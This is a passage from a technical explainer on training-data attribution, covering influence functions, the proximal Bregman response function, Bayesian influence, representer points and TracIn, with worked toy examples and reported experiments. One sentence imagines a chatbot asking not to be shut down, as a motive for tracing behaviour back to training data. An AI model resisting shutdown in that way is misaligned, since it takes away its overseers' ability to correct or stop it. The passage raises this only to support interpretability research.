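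Bae and colleagues then varied the settings for one network. More weight decay reduced all five parts, consistent with Basu and colleagues' findings, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, while depth had no strong effect. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger fraction of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap.

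### The proximal Bregman response function

If the scores don't approximate retraining, there may be some other procedure that they do approximate. Bae and colleagues found one and named it the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let θ_s be the parameters at which training stopped, converged or not. With the total-loss convention used above, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

D₁(θ) + ... + D_n(θ) + w ℓ_i(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ_s‖²,

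where w = −1 corresponds to removing example z_i.

Each D_j is a *Bregman divergence*, which measures how far the output for example z_j has moved from its current value. Write o for the output at θ and o_s for the output at θ_s. Then

D_j(θ) = (loss at o) − (loss at o_s) − (slope of the loss at o_s) · (o − o_s).

The Bregman divergence is the amount by which the loss at an output o exceeds its tangent line at the model's current output o_s. If the loss is half the squared residual, the divergence is ½(o − o_s)², which doesn't depend on the label. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising the divergences is equivalent to training on a dataset whose labels are the model's current predictions.

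The middle term, w ℓ_i(θ), represents the deletion. With w = −1, minimizing this term raises the loss on the example. The last term is the damping, which keeps the parameters near θ_s.

In neural networks, influence functions estimate how the current model would change if we pushed it to do worse on one example while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values.

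At w = 0 the minimum is θ_s, even if training was unfinished, because the divergences and the distance penalty are all zero there and can't be negative. The derivation of the influence score therefore still works with this objective in place of the training loss. It uses the second derivatives of the divergences at θ_s. The slope of D_j with respect to the output is zero there, so the curvature of the network's outputs has no effect, which leaves exactly G. The parameters change with w at the rate −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ_s), where I is the identity matrix. The damped Gauss–Newton score is thus an exact rate of change for the PBRF, as *Steering by Influence* also points out.

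The three-point model that stopped at t = 1.176 shows the difference in size. With the weight decay treated as a fourth example with label 0 and the damping set to zero, an example labelled 1 has a residual of −0.176 and a score of −0.176/4 = −0.044. Minimising the full PBRF objective with w = −1 raises the prediction to 1.176 + 0.176/3, or about 1.235, an increase of 0.059. Resuming training without the example raised the prediction by 0.491, or by 0.167 after subtracting the effect of training for longer. The PBRF increase is smaller than both because it uses the residual at the stopping point, which would have reached −0.5 by the end of training.

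### How well the scores match

Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the results of each procedure. For logistic regression, the correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was 0.999. For networks trained on a tenth of the digit dataset, the correlations were as follows.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished parameters | PBRF |
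|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The scores matched the PBRF closely but barely matched the results of retraining. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, from 0.52 for LeNet to 0.99 for AlexNet and the fully connected network, so the order of the examples was not always as reliable as it appears from the table.

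Bae and colleagues' correlations with warm-start retraining are much lower than many of those in Basu and colleagues' experiments, which also retrained from finished parameters. The choice of which examples to remove probably explains part of the difference. Basu and colleagues mostly removed the training images with the highest scores, and their correlations dropped when they removed images with unremarkable scores instead. Bae and colleagues removed images at random, and a typical image has a small effect that is hard to distinguish from other differences between training runs.

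Bae and colleagues also corrected for unfinished training in another way. They resumed training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. On four datasets, the correlation with the influence scores rose from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the apparent failure of influence functions in these tests therefore came from comparing a model that had trained for longer with one that had not. The PBRF still matched the scores better on all four datasets.

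The PBRF may be enough for some purposes. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a digit dataset, then used the PBRF to rank the images by each image's effect on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Ranking by ordinary influence scores also worked much better than checking images at random.

Later work has largely accepted this account. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats the PBRF as the quantity its scores approximate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

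### Whether the PBRF is worth estimating

Some readers have objected that, to interpret a model, they want to know how it would have behaved without a given training example. If a chatbot asks not to be shut down, a researcher may want to know whether it would still do so if certain stories had been missing from its training data. The PBRF instead describes a small adjustment to the finished chatbot, so even when the estimate is accurate, it's unclear whether a high score justifies saying that the model "relied on" a story.

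Defenders of influence functions usually reply that a local measurement can still show what the finished model has in common with its training data, and so how it generalises. The measurement resembles retraining from a point near the end of training instead of from the beginning. They concede that, because the measurement only covers parameters near the final ones, it will miss the effect of any example that triggered an abrupt change early in training and was not needed afterwards. Unrolled differentiation is meant to recover such effects by following an example's influence through every training step.

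Bae and colleagues defend influence functions on the grounds that their common uses don't depend on exact retraining. Their experiment with mislabelled digits supports this for data cleaning, where a person checks each flagged example anyway. It doesn't support using influence scores to settle what a model would have done without someone's work. For that question, the scores are better used to choose which retraining experiments to run.

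Using the PBRF as a standard is also somewhat circular. Wei and colleagues object that its unusual objective is tailored to be close to influence functions. The high correlations show that the linearisation and the solver introduce little error, which was not obvious beforehand, but they can't show that the objective is a good choice.

### Further training as the standard

Wei and colleagues propose a more generic standard, which is to continue ordinary training of the finished model with and without the example. Because each run shuffles the data differently, they average over many runs. In the sign convention used here, the standard is the average of

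(target function after further training on everything) − (target function after further training without z_i).

This is the two-run comparison that Bae and colleagues tried, with averaging added. It requires no special objective, but the experimenter has to choose how long to continue training. If the further training is too short, the effect may be too small to measure, and if it is too long, the result no longer describes the original model. Wei and colleagues leave open how much is right.

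They used the standard to test several attribution methods. The simplest are *first-order methods*, which leave out the Hessian and score each example by the product of two gradients, −∇f · ∇ℓ_i. If both runs train for one further step on their whole dataset, with step size η, their parameters differ by exactly −η∇ℓ_i, and the target function differs by about η times the score. Over more steps, curvature starts to matter. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the data soon stops the runs from moving further apart, while in flatter directions they keep drifting apart. The inverse Hessian accounts for this, so influence functions should do better than first-order methods over longer runs.

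Wei and colleagues ran experiments on four tabular datasets, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. In each experiment, they measured the effects of 50 or 100 training examples, averaging over 100 random orderings of the data. They compared these effects with each method's scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

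First-order scores were generally among the most accurate at first, but became less accurate with further training. Influence functions that solved the linear system iteratively stayed about as accurate and sometimes improved, but within the amount of training tested they never matched the highest similarity that the first-order methods reached. Wei and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that second derivatives give a better approximation over a longer range, though perhaps not an especially good one at any point.

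The two kinds of method also differed less than their formulas suggest. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian with a shortcut, gave scores almost proportional to the plain gradient products, typically with a similarity above 0.95, and it lost accuracy in much the same way. Every method's scores were much less similar to the standard for the image and sentiment models than for tabular data. Averaging over more orderings improved every method's similarity to the standard, sometimes only slightly, which suggests that part of the earlier disagreement was noise in the standard.

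### Bayesian influence functions

The methods so far describe a single trained model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a distribution of models, which avoids inverting the Hessian. The probability of parameters θ is proportional to e^(−L(θ)), so models with a lower training loss L are more probable. If L comes from a probabilistic model of the data, this distribution is the Bayesian *posterior*, with weight decay acting as the prior.

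The influence score becomes the rate at which the average of the target function over this distribution changes with the weight on one example. Adding weight w multiplies each model's probability by e^(−wℓ_i(θ)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Writing E for the average over the original distribution, the derivative at w = 0 is

−E[f ℓ_i] + E[f] E[ℓ_i] = −Cov(ℓ_i, f).

The first term comes from the changed probabilities and the second from the rescaling. Their sum is the negative covariance between the example's loss and the target function. If models that fit the example badly tend to make high predictions, extra weight on the example makes those models less probable, and the average prediction falls.

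In the three-point example, L(t) equals 2(t − 1.5)² plus a constant, so the distribution is a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and variance 1/4. Write t = 1.5 + u, where u has mean 0 and variance 1/4. The loss on an example with label y is

½(y − t)² = ½(y − 1.5)² − (y − 1.5)u + ½u².

The first term is constant, so it has no covariance with the prediction. The second has covariance −(y − 1.5)/4. The third has none, because the average of u³ is zero for a symmetric distribution. The negative covariance is therefore exactly (y − 1.5)/4, which gives scores of −1/8, −1/8 and +5/8, the same as the inverse Hessian gives.

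The two methods can differ for other target functions, even in this model. When the target function is half the squared error on a test input labelled 2, the ordinary scores are +1/16 for each example labelled 1 and −5/16 for the example labelled 4. The Bayesian scores are +1/32 and −11/32, lower by 1/32 in each case. They are lower because extra weight on any example narrows the distribution as well as moving its centre, and narrowing it reduces the average squared error. Kreer and colleagues show that the ordinary score is the leading term of the Bayesian score in models where the ordinary score is well defined.

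For a neural network, the full distribution is intractable, and most of it has little to do with the model under study. Kreer and colleagues therefore penalize the squared distance from the trained parameters, as damping does. They then sample nearby models by running gradient descent with random noise at each step, record each sampled model's losses on the training and test examples, and compute the covariances. The method works for any differentiable network and doesn't require the trained parameters to be at a minimum.

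The Bayesian scores were tested by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checking whether the scores predicted the resulting losses. They were compared with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation to the Gauss–Newton Hessian and one of the strongest existing methods. The Bayesian scores did slightly better than EK-FAC with smaller sets of training data and slightly worse with larger ones, though the difference with larger sets was within the margin of error. They consistently beat the other two methods tested, one of which compared gradients directly.

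EK-FAC was about five times faster on this network of around two million parameters. On the largest language models tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster, but that comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC needs a large initial computation, which is more worthwhile when there are many queries. Kreer and colleagues did not check the scores for the largest models by retraining.

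The method's main weakness is sampling. Standard guarantees that the noisy descent will represent the distribution correctly may not hold for neural networks, so the covariances can be biased even with many samples. The strength of the distance penalty determines which models count as nearby. Kreer and colleagues have no rigorous rule for choosing this strength, though their retraining results were stable across a wide range of settings. Changing it, like changing the damping, affects both the quantity being estimated and the accuracy of the estimate.

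## Representer points: splitting a prediction by last-layer similarity

The representer point method expresses a network's output as a sum with one term per training example, where each term is a weight multiplied by a similarity. Influence scores are built from much the same quantities, but they can't serve as shares of a prediction because they sum to zero once weight decay is given its own score.

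### The representer theorem

A linear model turns each input x into a feature vector φ(x) by a fixed rule and predicts the dot product θ · φ(x). Training chooses the θ that minimises the total loss plus ½c‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and c is the strength of the penalty.

According to the *representer theorem*, the trained θ is always a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. We can split any θ into a weighted sum of those vectors and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder has a dot product of zero with every training example's features, so it doesn't affect the training predictions or the loss, but it increases the penalty unless it is zero. The remainder is therefore zero at the minimum.

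Writing α_i for the weight on example z_i, the prediction for a new input x becomes

θ · φ(x) = α₁ k(x₁, x) + ... + α_n k(x_n, x), where k(x_i, x) = φ(x_i) · φ(x).

The function k is a *kernel*, which measures how similar two inputs are, and α_i is the example's *representer value*. Kimeldorf and Wahba proved the first version of the theorem for squared loss, and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola extended it in 2001 to other losses and penalties. The theorem's main use was to save computation, since n weights can replace a very large or even infinite number of parameters.

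### Applying the theorem to a network

The last layer of a deep network is usually linear in its parameters, even though the network as a whole isn't. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) treats everything before the last layer as a fixed rule for computing features. The method explains the scores that the last layer computes from those features, one for each class, before a final function turns them into probabilities.

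Let g_i be the derivative of example z_i's loss with respect to the network's score for that example. By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's parameters is g_i φ(x_i). If the last layer has converged, the gradients of the losses and the penalty cancel:

g₁ φ(x₁) + ... + g_n φ(x_n) + cθ = 0.

Solving for θ gives a weighted sum of feature vectors with

α_i = −g_i / c.

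Yeh and colleagues use the average loss and a penalty of λ‖θ‖², so their c is 2λn. The derivation assumes only that the gradient is zero, so it holds at any stationary point of the last layer's training objective, even if a better minimum exists.

For the "deer" score of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the factor −g_i is 1 − p if the training image is labeled deer and −p otherwise, where p is the probability of "deer" that the model gives that image. Training images labeled deer that resemble the test image therefore raise its deer score, and Yeh and colleagues call them *excitatory*. Similar images with other labels lower the score, and they call these *inhibitory*.

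### Residuals as contributions

The three-point model has a single feature, which equals 1 for every input, so all the similarities are 1. The penalty strength is also 1, and −g_i is the residual. The contributions are therefore the residuals, −1/2, −1/2 and +5/2, which sum to 3/2.

| Example | Label | Influence score | Leave-one-out effect | Label share | Representer contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
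| z₁ | 1 | −1/8 | −1/6 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| z₂ | 1 | −1/8 | −1/6 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| z₃ | 4 | 5/8 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/2 |
| Sum | 6 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

We can picture this as a balance of forces. The penalty pulls t towards zero with a force equal to t, and each example pulls t towards its own label with a force equal to its residual. The forces balance at t = 1.5, so the residuals add up to 1.5.

Removing an example labelled 1 while holding the other two residuals fixed would raise t by 1/2, to −1/2 + 5/2 = 2. Retraining gives 5/3 instead, because the other residuals change as t moves. The gap is wider for the example labelled 4. Removing it with the other residuals fixed would lower t to −1, even though both remaining labels are 1, whereas retraining gives 2/3.

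Influence scores include this response from the other examples, and representer contributions leave it out. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) left the exact relation between the two methods for future work, but for a linear model with this penalty it is short:

influence score = −g_i φ(x_i) · H⁻¹ φ(x)

representer contribution = −g_i φ(x_i) · φ(x) / c.

The Hessian H is the curvature of the penalty, which is c in every direction, plus the curvature of every example's loss. In the three-point model, this is 1 + 3 = 4. The representer formula uses only the penalty's curvature, 1, so its numbers are four times as large.

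The label shares also sum to 3/2, but the signs for the first two examples are reversed. The theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two splits. Tsai and colleagues prove that the weights aren't unique when some feature vectors are linear combinations of others, which always happens when there are more training examples than features.

Like its influence score, an example's representer contribution is zero if the model fits the example perfectly. With the labels 1, 2 and 5, the contributions are −1, 0 and 3.

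### Mislabelled cars and hidden antelopes

Yeh and colleagues tested the weights on data cleaning. They trained a logistic regression to tell cars from horses in CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels flipped, and its test accuracy was only 0.55. A simulated person then checked the images in order of absolute representer value and corrected the wrong labels. Over five random splits, representer values and influence functions both beat checking at random. They uncovered about as many wrong labels as each other, but retraining on the corrected data gave higher test accuracy with representer values than with influence functions.

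The result is less informative about representer points than it looks because the ranking uses only the weights, not the similarity that distinguishes the method. In logistic regression, this is the same as ranking by training loss, since both depend only on the probability given to the wrong label.

Similarity does matter in their second experiment, which examined the mistakes of a ResNet-50 on animal photographs. The network had a test accuracy above 90%, but it misclassified 15 of the 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for the antelope score. Those four images contain antelopes but are labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that such images train the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears beside something bigger, and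 they suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image. The explanation is plausible, and a person could act on it, but confirming that the four images cause the errors would require retraining without them.

The method's clearest advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10, influence functions took an average of 267 seconds to score all the training images for one test image. Representer points took a tenth of a second, after a single 7-second preparation step.

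Yeh and colleagues also found that for over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, every influence score was exactly zero. Much of this probably comes from their choice of target function. They computed influence on the test loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident and correct, but used representer points to decompose the class score. Influence functions can also be computed for the class score.

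### Refitting the last layer

The contributions add up to the prediction only if training included the penalty and the last layer has converged. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the last layer has rarely converged when training ends, so Yeh and colleagues refit it. For a network that someone else trained, they add the penalty and replace the labels with the network's outputs. This makes the refitted layer imitate the original. On CIFAR-10, the refitted layer's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original outputs.

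Refitting the last layer to imitate the network's outputs can lose the reasons for those outputs. In the three-point example, the refit would replace all three labels with 1.5. With a penalty of 1, the new prediction is 4.5/4 = 1.125, and each example contributes 0.375. Weakening the penalty brings the prediction back towards 1.5 and each contribution towards 1/2, but the contributions stay equal even though the labels are 1, 1 and 4. In a real network, the contributions would differ because the inputs do, but a label could affect them only through what the original network had learned from it.

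Fitting to the true labels avoids this problem, but the weights can become very large when the penalty is small, because each weight is a loss derivative divided by c. With a penalty of 0.01, the three-point model would predict 1.993, with contributions of about −99.3, −99.3 and +200.7. As the penalty shrinks further, the prediction approaches 2 while the contributions grow without limit. In a model flexible enough to fit every label, the weights can stay finite because the residuals shrink along with the penalty. Otherwise, the contributions are a poor basis for paying data owners, since they depend heavily on a setting that has almost no effect on the prediction.

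Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, showed that changing the penalty can change which training images rank as most influential. They refitted the last layer of an image classifier with penalties from 0.00001 to 0.1 and listed the three most influential training images for one test image. The lists for the weakest and strongest penalties had no image in common.

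They also found the opposite problem, that rankings varied too little between test images. With the penalty fixed, four test images from the same predicted class had the same top three training images in the same order. A few training examples with large loss derivatives dominated the rankings, and the last-layer features of test images in one class differed too little to change the order. This makes the antelope result harder to interpret. The twelve similar mistakes might have the same four inhibitory images because they share a cause, or partly because the ranking hardly changes from one antelope image to the next.

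### The local Jacobian expansion

Sui and colleagues replace the penalty with a local approximation. They start from the trained last layer θ†, assume that its average loss gradient is close to zero, and move a short distance away by taking one step that *increases* the loss. Call the new parameters θ*. Approximating the gradient near θ* by a straight line gives

0 ≈ (average gradient at θ*) + H (θ† − θ*),

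where H is the Hessian of the average loss at θ*. Solving for θ† amounts to a Newton step back to the trained parameters. Since the average gradient is a sum over examples, the step splits into one piece per example, and so does the prediction:

contribution of z_i = (1/n) [θ* · φ(x) − φ(x) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ*)].

Sui and colleagues then rewrite this as a weight times a similarity, which involves dividing by a feature vector. The form above gives the same total without the division.

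In the three-point example, if each example's loss includes a third of the weight decay, the formula gives each example its label divided by 4, whatever θ* is. The results, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, are the label shares. An example that the model fits perfectly now also receives a share, such as the middle one when the labels are 1, 2 and 5, which gets 1/2.

The reason is clear when θ* is very close to θ†. The first term becomes an equal share of the prediction, 1.5/3 = 1/2, and the second becomes the example's influence score, which is −1/4, −1/4 or +1/2 under this treatment of the penalty. So the method divides the prediction equally, then adjusts each share by the influence score. The shares add up to the prediction, but an example with no bearing on the test input would still receive 1/n of it, which is hard to justify as credit.

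Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so the rankings should closely match those of influence functions. Sui and colleagues found similar rankings, and for one CIFAR-10 test image, the two methods chose the same three training images as the strongest support. The lists now differed between test images of the same class. For the image they checked, the top three stayed the same when they varied the size of the step away from θ† by a factor of 20.

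The expansion improved data cleaning only slightly. Sui and colleagues flipped 20–30% of the labels in three datasets, then checked examples in order of the size of each one's contribution to its own prediction. After they had checked 40% of the data, the expansion's ranking had led them to about 3% more of the wrong labels than the original method's in a set of images (around 60 labels), and about 1% more in a set of film reviews (around 35).

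The expansion seems to assume that training has at least roughly converged, although Hammoudeh and Lowd say it doesn't. Its derivation starts by setting the gradient to roughly zero, and Sui and colleagues themselves list early stopping as an exception. The expansion does remove the need to refit the model, so the explanation concerns the original model.

### What the last layer leaves out

Both versions treat the features as fixed, although most of what a deep network learns is how to compute them. If a training example taught an early layer to detect stripes, and the last layer then fits that example easily, the example's loss derivative is small, and so is its representer value. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite their own finding that some attacks on training data are visible only in a network's first layer.

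*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) reports a test of label cleaning that illustrates a weakness of relying on the end of training. A ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of its labels wrong reached 99.6% training accuracy, so it had memorised nearly all the errors. Checking the first 20% of images ranked by representer value found less than half of the wrong labels, and last-layer influence functions did no better. A method that followed the last layer's gradients through training found over 80% of them.

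Removing examples and retraining is a more direct test. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) applied it to BERT models that classified comments as toxic or not, removing the 10 to 100 training comments that each method ranked as most supportive of a correct prediction. The model's output for the correct class fell by an average of 0.008 with representer points, and by 0.100 with a method that compares gradients in the first layer, where the network stores its representations of words. On news articles, the drops were 0.016 and 0.166. Influence functions restricted to the last layer did about as badly as representer points, so the choice of layer seems to matter more here than the formula.

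The reason the last layer does badly is less settled. Yeh, Taly and colleagues attribute it to a *cancellation effect*, in which examples push the same parameters strongly in opposite directions, so many examples get large scores even though the parameters barely change. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes this with a counterexample in which including parameters with high cancellation improves the estimates. The counterexample weakens the case for using cancellation to choose a layer, but it doesn't account for the last layer's weak results in the removal tests.

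Representer points do much better on models that have no earlier layers, such as logistic regression. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, trained logistic regressions on two text datasets and one of handwritten digits, then removed the 1–5% of examples that each method ranked as most supportive of a prediction. Representer points lowered the prediction scores about as much as influence functions did and were 28 to 45 times faster.

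Those models used a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters, which sets many of them to zero, so the standard formula didn't strictly apply. Tsai, Yu and colleagues derived a version that does. It multiplies each feature's part of the similarity by the absolute value of that feature's parameter, so features the model doesn't use contribute nothing. On all three datasets, removing the examples this version ranked highest lowered the scores more than removing those the standard version ranked highest. The drop was 15% larger on one dataset and 73% larger on another.

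## Adding up contributions along the training run

Representer points decompose a prediction using only the last layer of the trained model. Gradient descent allows another decomposition, which covers every layer and every training step. Each parameter update is a sum of contributions from training examples, so the change it causes in the output is also a sum of contributions from those examples, at least approximately.

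### The path decomposition

Let θ_m be the parameters after m steps, η_m the size of the next step, and R the weight decay penalty. One step of gradient descent is

θ_{m+1} = θ_m − η_m [∇ℓ₁(θ_m) + ... + ∇ℓ_n(θ_m) + ∇R(θ_m)].

If the step is short, the target function changes by about its gradient times the movement of the parameters:

f(θ_{m+1}) − f(θ_m) ≈ ∇f(θ_m) · (θ_{m+1} − θ_m).

Substituting the first line into the second gives one term for each example and one for weight decay. The *path contribution* of an example is the total of its terms over the whole run:

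path contribution of z_i = −η₀ ∇f(θ₀) · ∇ℓ_i(θ₀) − η₁ ∇f(θ₁) · ∇ℓ_i(θ₁) − ...

Adding up the changes over all the steps cancels the intermediate values of f, so the contributions, including the one from weight decay, sum to approximately the final value of f minus its value in the untrained model. They are therefore a decomposition that starts from the untrained model.

In the three-point example, the target function is t itself, so the first-order approximation is exact. Training starts at t = 0 with a step size of 1/8. On the first step, the residuals equal the labels, so the examples add 1/8, 1/8 and 4/8 to t. Weight decay adds nothing, so t becomes 3/4. The residuals are now 1/4, 1/4 and 13/4, so on the second step the examples add 1/32, 1/32 and 13/32, while weight decay subtracts 3/32. After two steps, the examples have contributed 5/32, 5/32 and 29/32, and weight decay has contributed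 −3/32. These sum to the prediction, 9/8.

The table shows what happens if training continues.

| Steps | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Weight decay | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.906 | −0.094 | 1.125 |
| 6 | −0.006 | −0.006 | 2.244 | −0.756 | 1.477 |
| 10 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 3.500 | −1.500 | 1.499 |
| 100 | −5.875 | −5.875 | 31.625 | −18.375 | 1.500 |

The prediction settles within about ten steps, but the contributions keep growing. Once t is at 1.5, the third example pushes it up by 5/16 at each step, and the others push it down by 1/16, 1/16 and 3/16. These pushes cancel, so t stays at 1.5, but each push still adds to its example's total. The totals for the first two examples also change sign. Both examples push t up while it is below 1 and down afterwards, and by the sixth step the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones.

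The model after a hundred steps is almost identical to the model after ten, but the third example's share is nine times as large. Anyone who wanted to pay data owners by path contribution would have to justify the number of training steps as well as the method. The contributions converge if the model comes to fit every example, so that all the gradients go to zero, or if the step sizes shrink fast enough.

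Path contributions give credit to examples that the finished model fits perfectly. With the labels 1, 2 and 5, the middle example's influence score, leave-one-out effect and representer contribution were all zero. Its residual starts at 2 and halves with each step, so its path contribution is (2 + 1 + 1/2 + ...)/8 = 1/2, which happens to equal its label share.

### TracIn and its checkpoints

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* introduced path contributions for test losses under the name TracIn. TracIn uses the opposite sign from the one used here, so a positive score means the example reduced the test loss.

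The paper begins with an idealised version in which training uses one example at a time and each example gets credit for the whole change in the test loss during its own steps. These contributions add up exactly to the total change in the test loss, and computing them requires no gradients of the test loss. But the engineer has to know the test input during training, and when each step uses a batch of examples, there is no obvious way to divide the batch's effect among them. (Shapley values, from game theory, are one way.) The first-order version avoids this problem because the gradients of the examples in a batch add up.

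The approximation was good in the one network where the paper checked it step by step, a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. Over 100 random test images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step was 0.978.

Storing the parameters at every step is impractical for a long run, so TracInCP uses a few *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters that engineers save at intervals anyway. It computes the gradient product at each checkpoint, multiplies it by the step size and adds up the results. The total is roughly right if training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints. TracInCP also ignores the order in which training visited the examples. The paper describes this as a small advantage because the order would differ in another run.

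TracIn scores depend on which checkpoints are used. In the digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full TracIn scores than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. In a CIFAR-10 network, early checkpoints exposed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while later checkpoints exposed more of the mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

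This may explain why TracInCP found so many more mislabelled images than methods that use only the final model. It ranked each image by its effect on its own loss, which is the sum over checkpoints of the step size times the squared length of the image's gradient. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, the image's gradient is almost zero, but it will have been large for much of the run. The scores can identify such images without being correct as shares or as predictions of retraining. TracInCP can even score an example that was never in the training data, but that score can only mean how much the example would have helped if the model had been trained on it at each checkpoint.

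The paper argues that TracIn measures something more useful than leave-one-out retraining does when the data contain near-copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing. That is a good reason to prefer path contributions for assigning credit, but not for predicting the effect of a deletion.

### Path kernels

Path contributions also somewhat resemble the weighted similarities in the representer theorem. Domingos (2020) claimed in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that the resemblance is close enough to make deep networks a kind of kernel machine, a model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples.

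The derivation lets the step size shrink towards zero, so that training follows a smooth path. Write y(x) for the network's output on input x. By the chain rule, the gradient of an example's loss is its loss derivative, g_i, times the gradient of the output, ∇y(x_i). The output on a test input x therefore changes at the rate

−g₁ ∇y(x₁) · ∇y(x) − ... − g_n ∇y(x_n) · ∇y(x).

The product ∇y(x_i) · ∇y(x) is the *tangent kernel*. It is large when the parameter changes that raise one output also raise the other. Adding it up over the training run gives the *path kernel*, K(x, x_i). Domingos then multiplies and divides each example's total contribution by its path kernel, which gives

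final output = initial output + a₁ K(x, x₁) + ... + a_n K(x, x_n).

Each weight a_i is an average of −g_i over the run, with each moment weighted by the tangent kernel between x_i and x at that moment. The first term includes any contribution from weight decay.

In the three-point example, the tangent kernel is always 1, so the path kernel equals the length of training. Each weight is the example's average residual. As training continues, these averages approach −1/2, −1/2 and 5/2, which are the representer values. The contributions still grow without limit because the path kernel does.

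In a deep network, the weight on a training example depends on the test input. Suppose an example has a loss derivative of −4 in the first half of training and −1 in the second, and each half lasts one unit of time. One test input is similar to the example only in the first half (a tangent kernel of 1, then 0), and another only in the second (0, then 1). Both inputs have a path kernel of 1 with the example, but the example's weight is 4 for the first input and 1 for the second, so no single weight would give both contributions.

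Domingos acknowledges this in a remark and considers the weights similar enough in role to ordinary ones, but it still weakens his claim considerably. An ordinary kernel machine learns its weights once and then needs only the similarities to make a new prediction. Here, finding the weights for a new input requires going back through the whole training run with that input. Doing so already gives the contributions, so the formula re-expresses the prediction without providing a simpler way to make it.

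The theorem is compatible with a network that learns useful features and so changes which inputs count as similar, because the tangent kernel changes during training along a path that depends on the data. Domingos's further conclusion, that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of data, therefore doesn't follow.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) requires the stricter definition, under which neither the weights nor the constant term may depend on the test input. It also removes the assumption of tiny steps. Gradient descent computes the training gradients once at the start of each step, so they stay fixed while the parameters move in a straight line. The test input's gradient changes along that line, so the paper uses its average over the line instead of its value at the start.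 By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this gives the exact change in the output.

The three-point example shows the difference if the target function is half the squared error on a test input labelled 2. The first step moves t from 0 to 3/4, and the error falls from 2 to 0.781, a drop of 1.219. The slope of the error at the start is −2, so the first-order estimate of the drop is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. The slope at the end of the step is −1.25 and the average over the step is −1.625. Using the average slope gives the actual drop, 1.625 × 3/4 = 1.219.

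The exact result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step, whose weights don't depend on the test input. To merge them into a single machine, Bell and colleagues require the loss derivatives to stay constant throughout training. Squared error doesn't meet this condition, because the residuals change. Cross-entropy meets it if the output is the log-probability of each class, since the loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class and its derivative is always −1. This is something of a technicality, because the information about how badly the model fits each example has moved from the weights into the kernel, which now compares gradients of log-probabilities. The equivalence also requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they set its last layer to zero.

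The contributions of the examples add up exactly to the change in the output whether or not the sum qualifies as a kernel machine, so that question matters little for attribution. Bell and colleagues computed the sum for small image classifiers to within rounding error.

### Three rules for carrying credit forward

A path contribution keeps every past push at its original value, even if later training undid it. Other methods revise the earlier credit as training goes on. In the three-point example, the methods differ only in the factor by which they multiply an example's existing credit at each step. They then add the example's new push, which is 1/8 of its residual.

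A factor of 1 leaves past credit unchanged and gives the path contributions.

Multiplying each example's past credit by 7/8 at every step accounts for weight decay. The penalty's strength is 1, so weight decay removes 1/8 of the current t at each step of gradient descent, and the multiplication removes the same fraction of each example's credit. The credits then add up to t after every step, without a separate share for weight decay. Each step also adds 1/8 of an example's residual to its credit, so the credit stops changing when it equals the residual, which is the example's representer value.

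A factor of 1/2 also accounts for how the other examples respond. If an example raises t by a small amount, every residual falls by that amount, so all the later pushes are weaker. The curvature of the whole loss is 4, so one step removes 4/8, or half, of any disturbance. With this factor, the credits settle at a quarter of the residuals, and these values are the influence scores.

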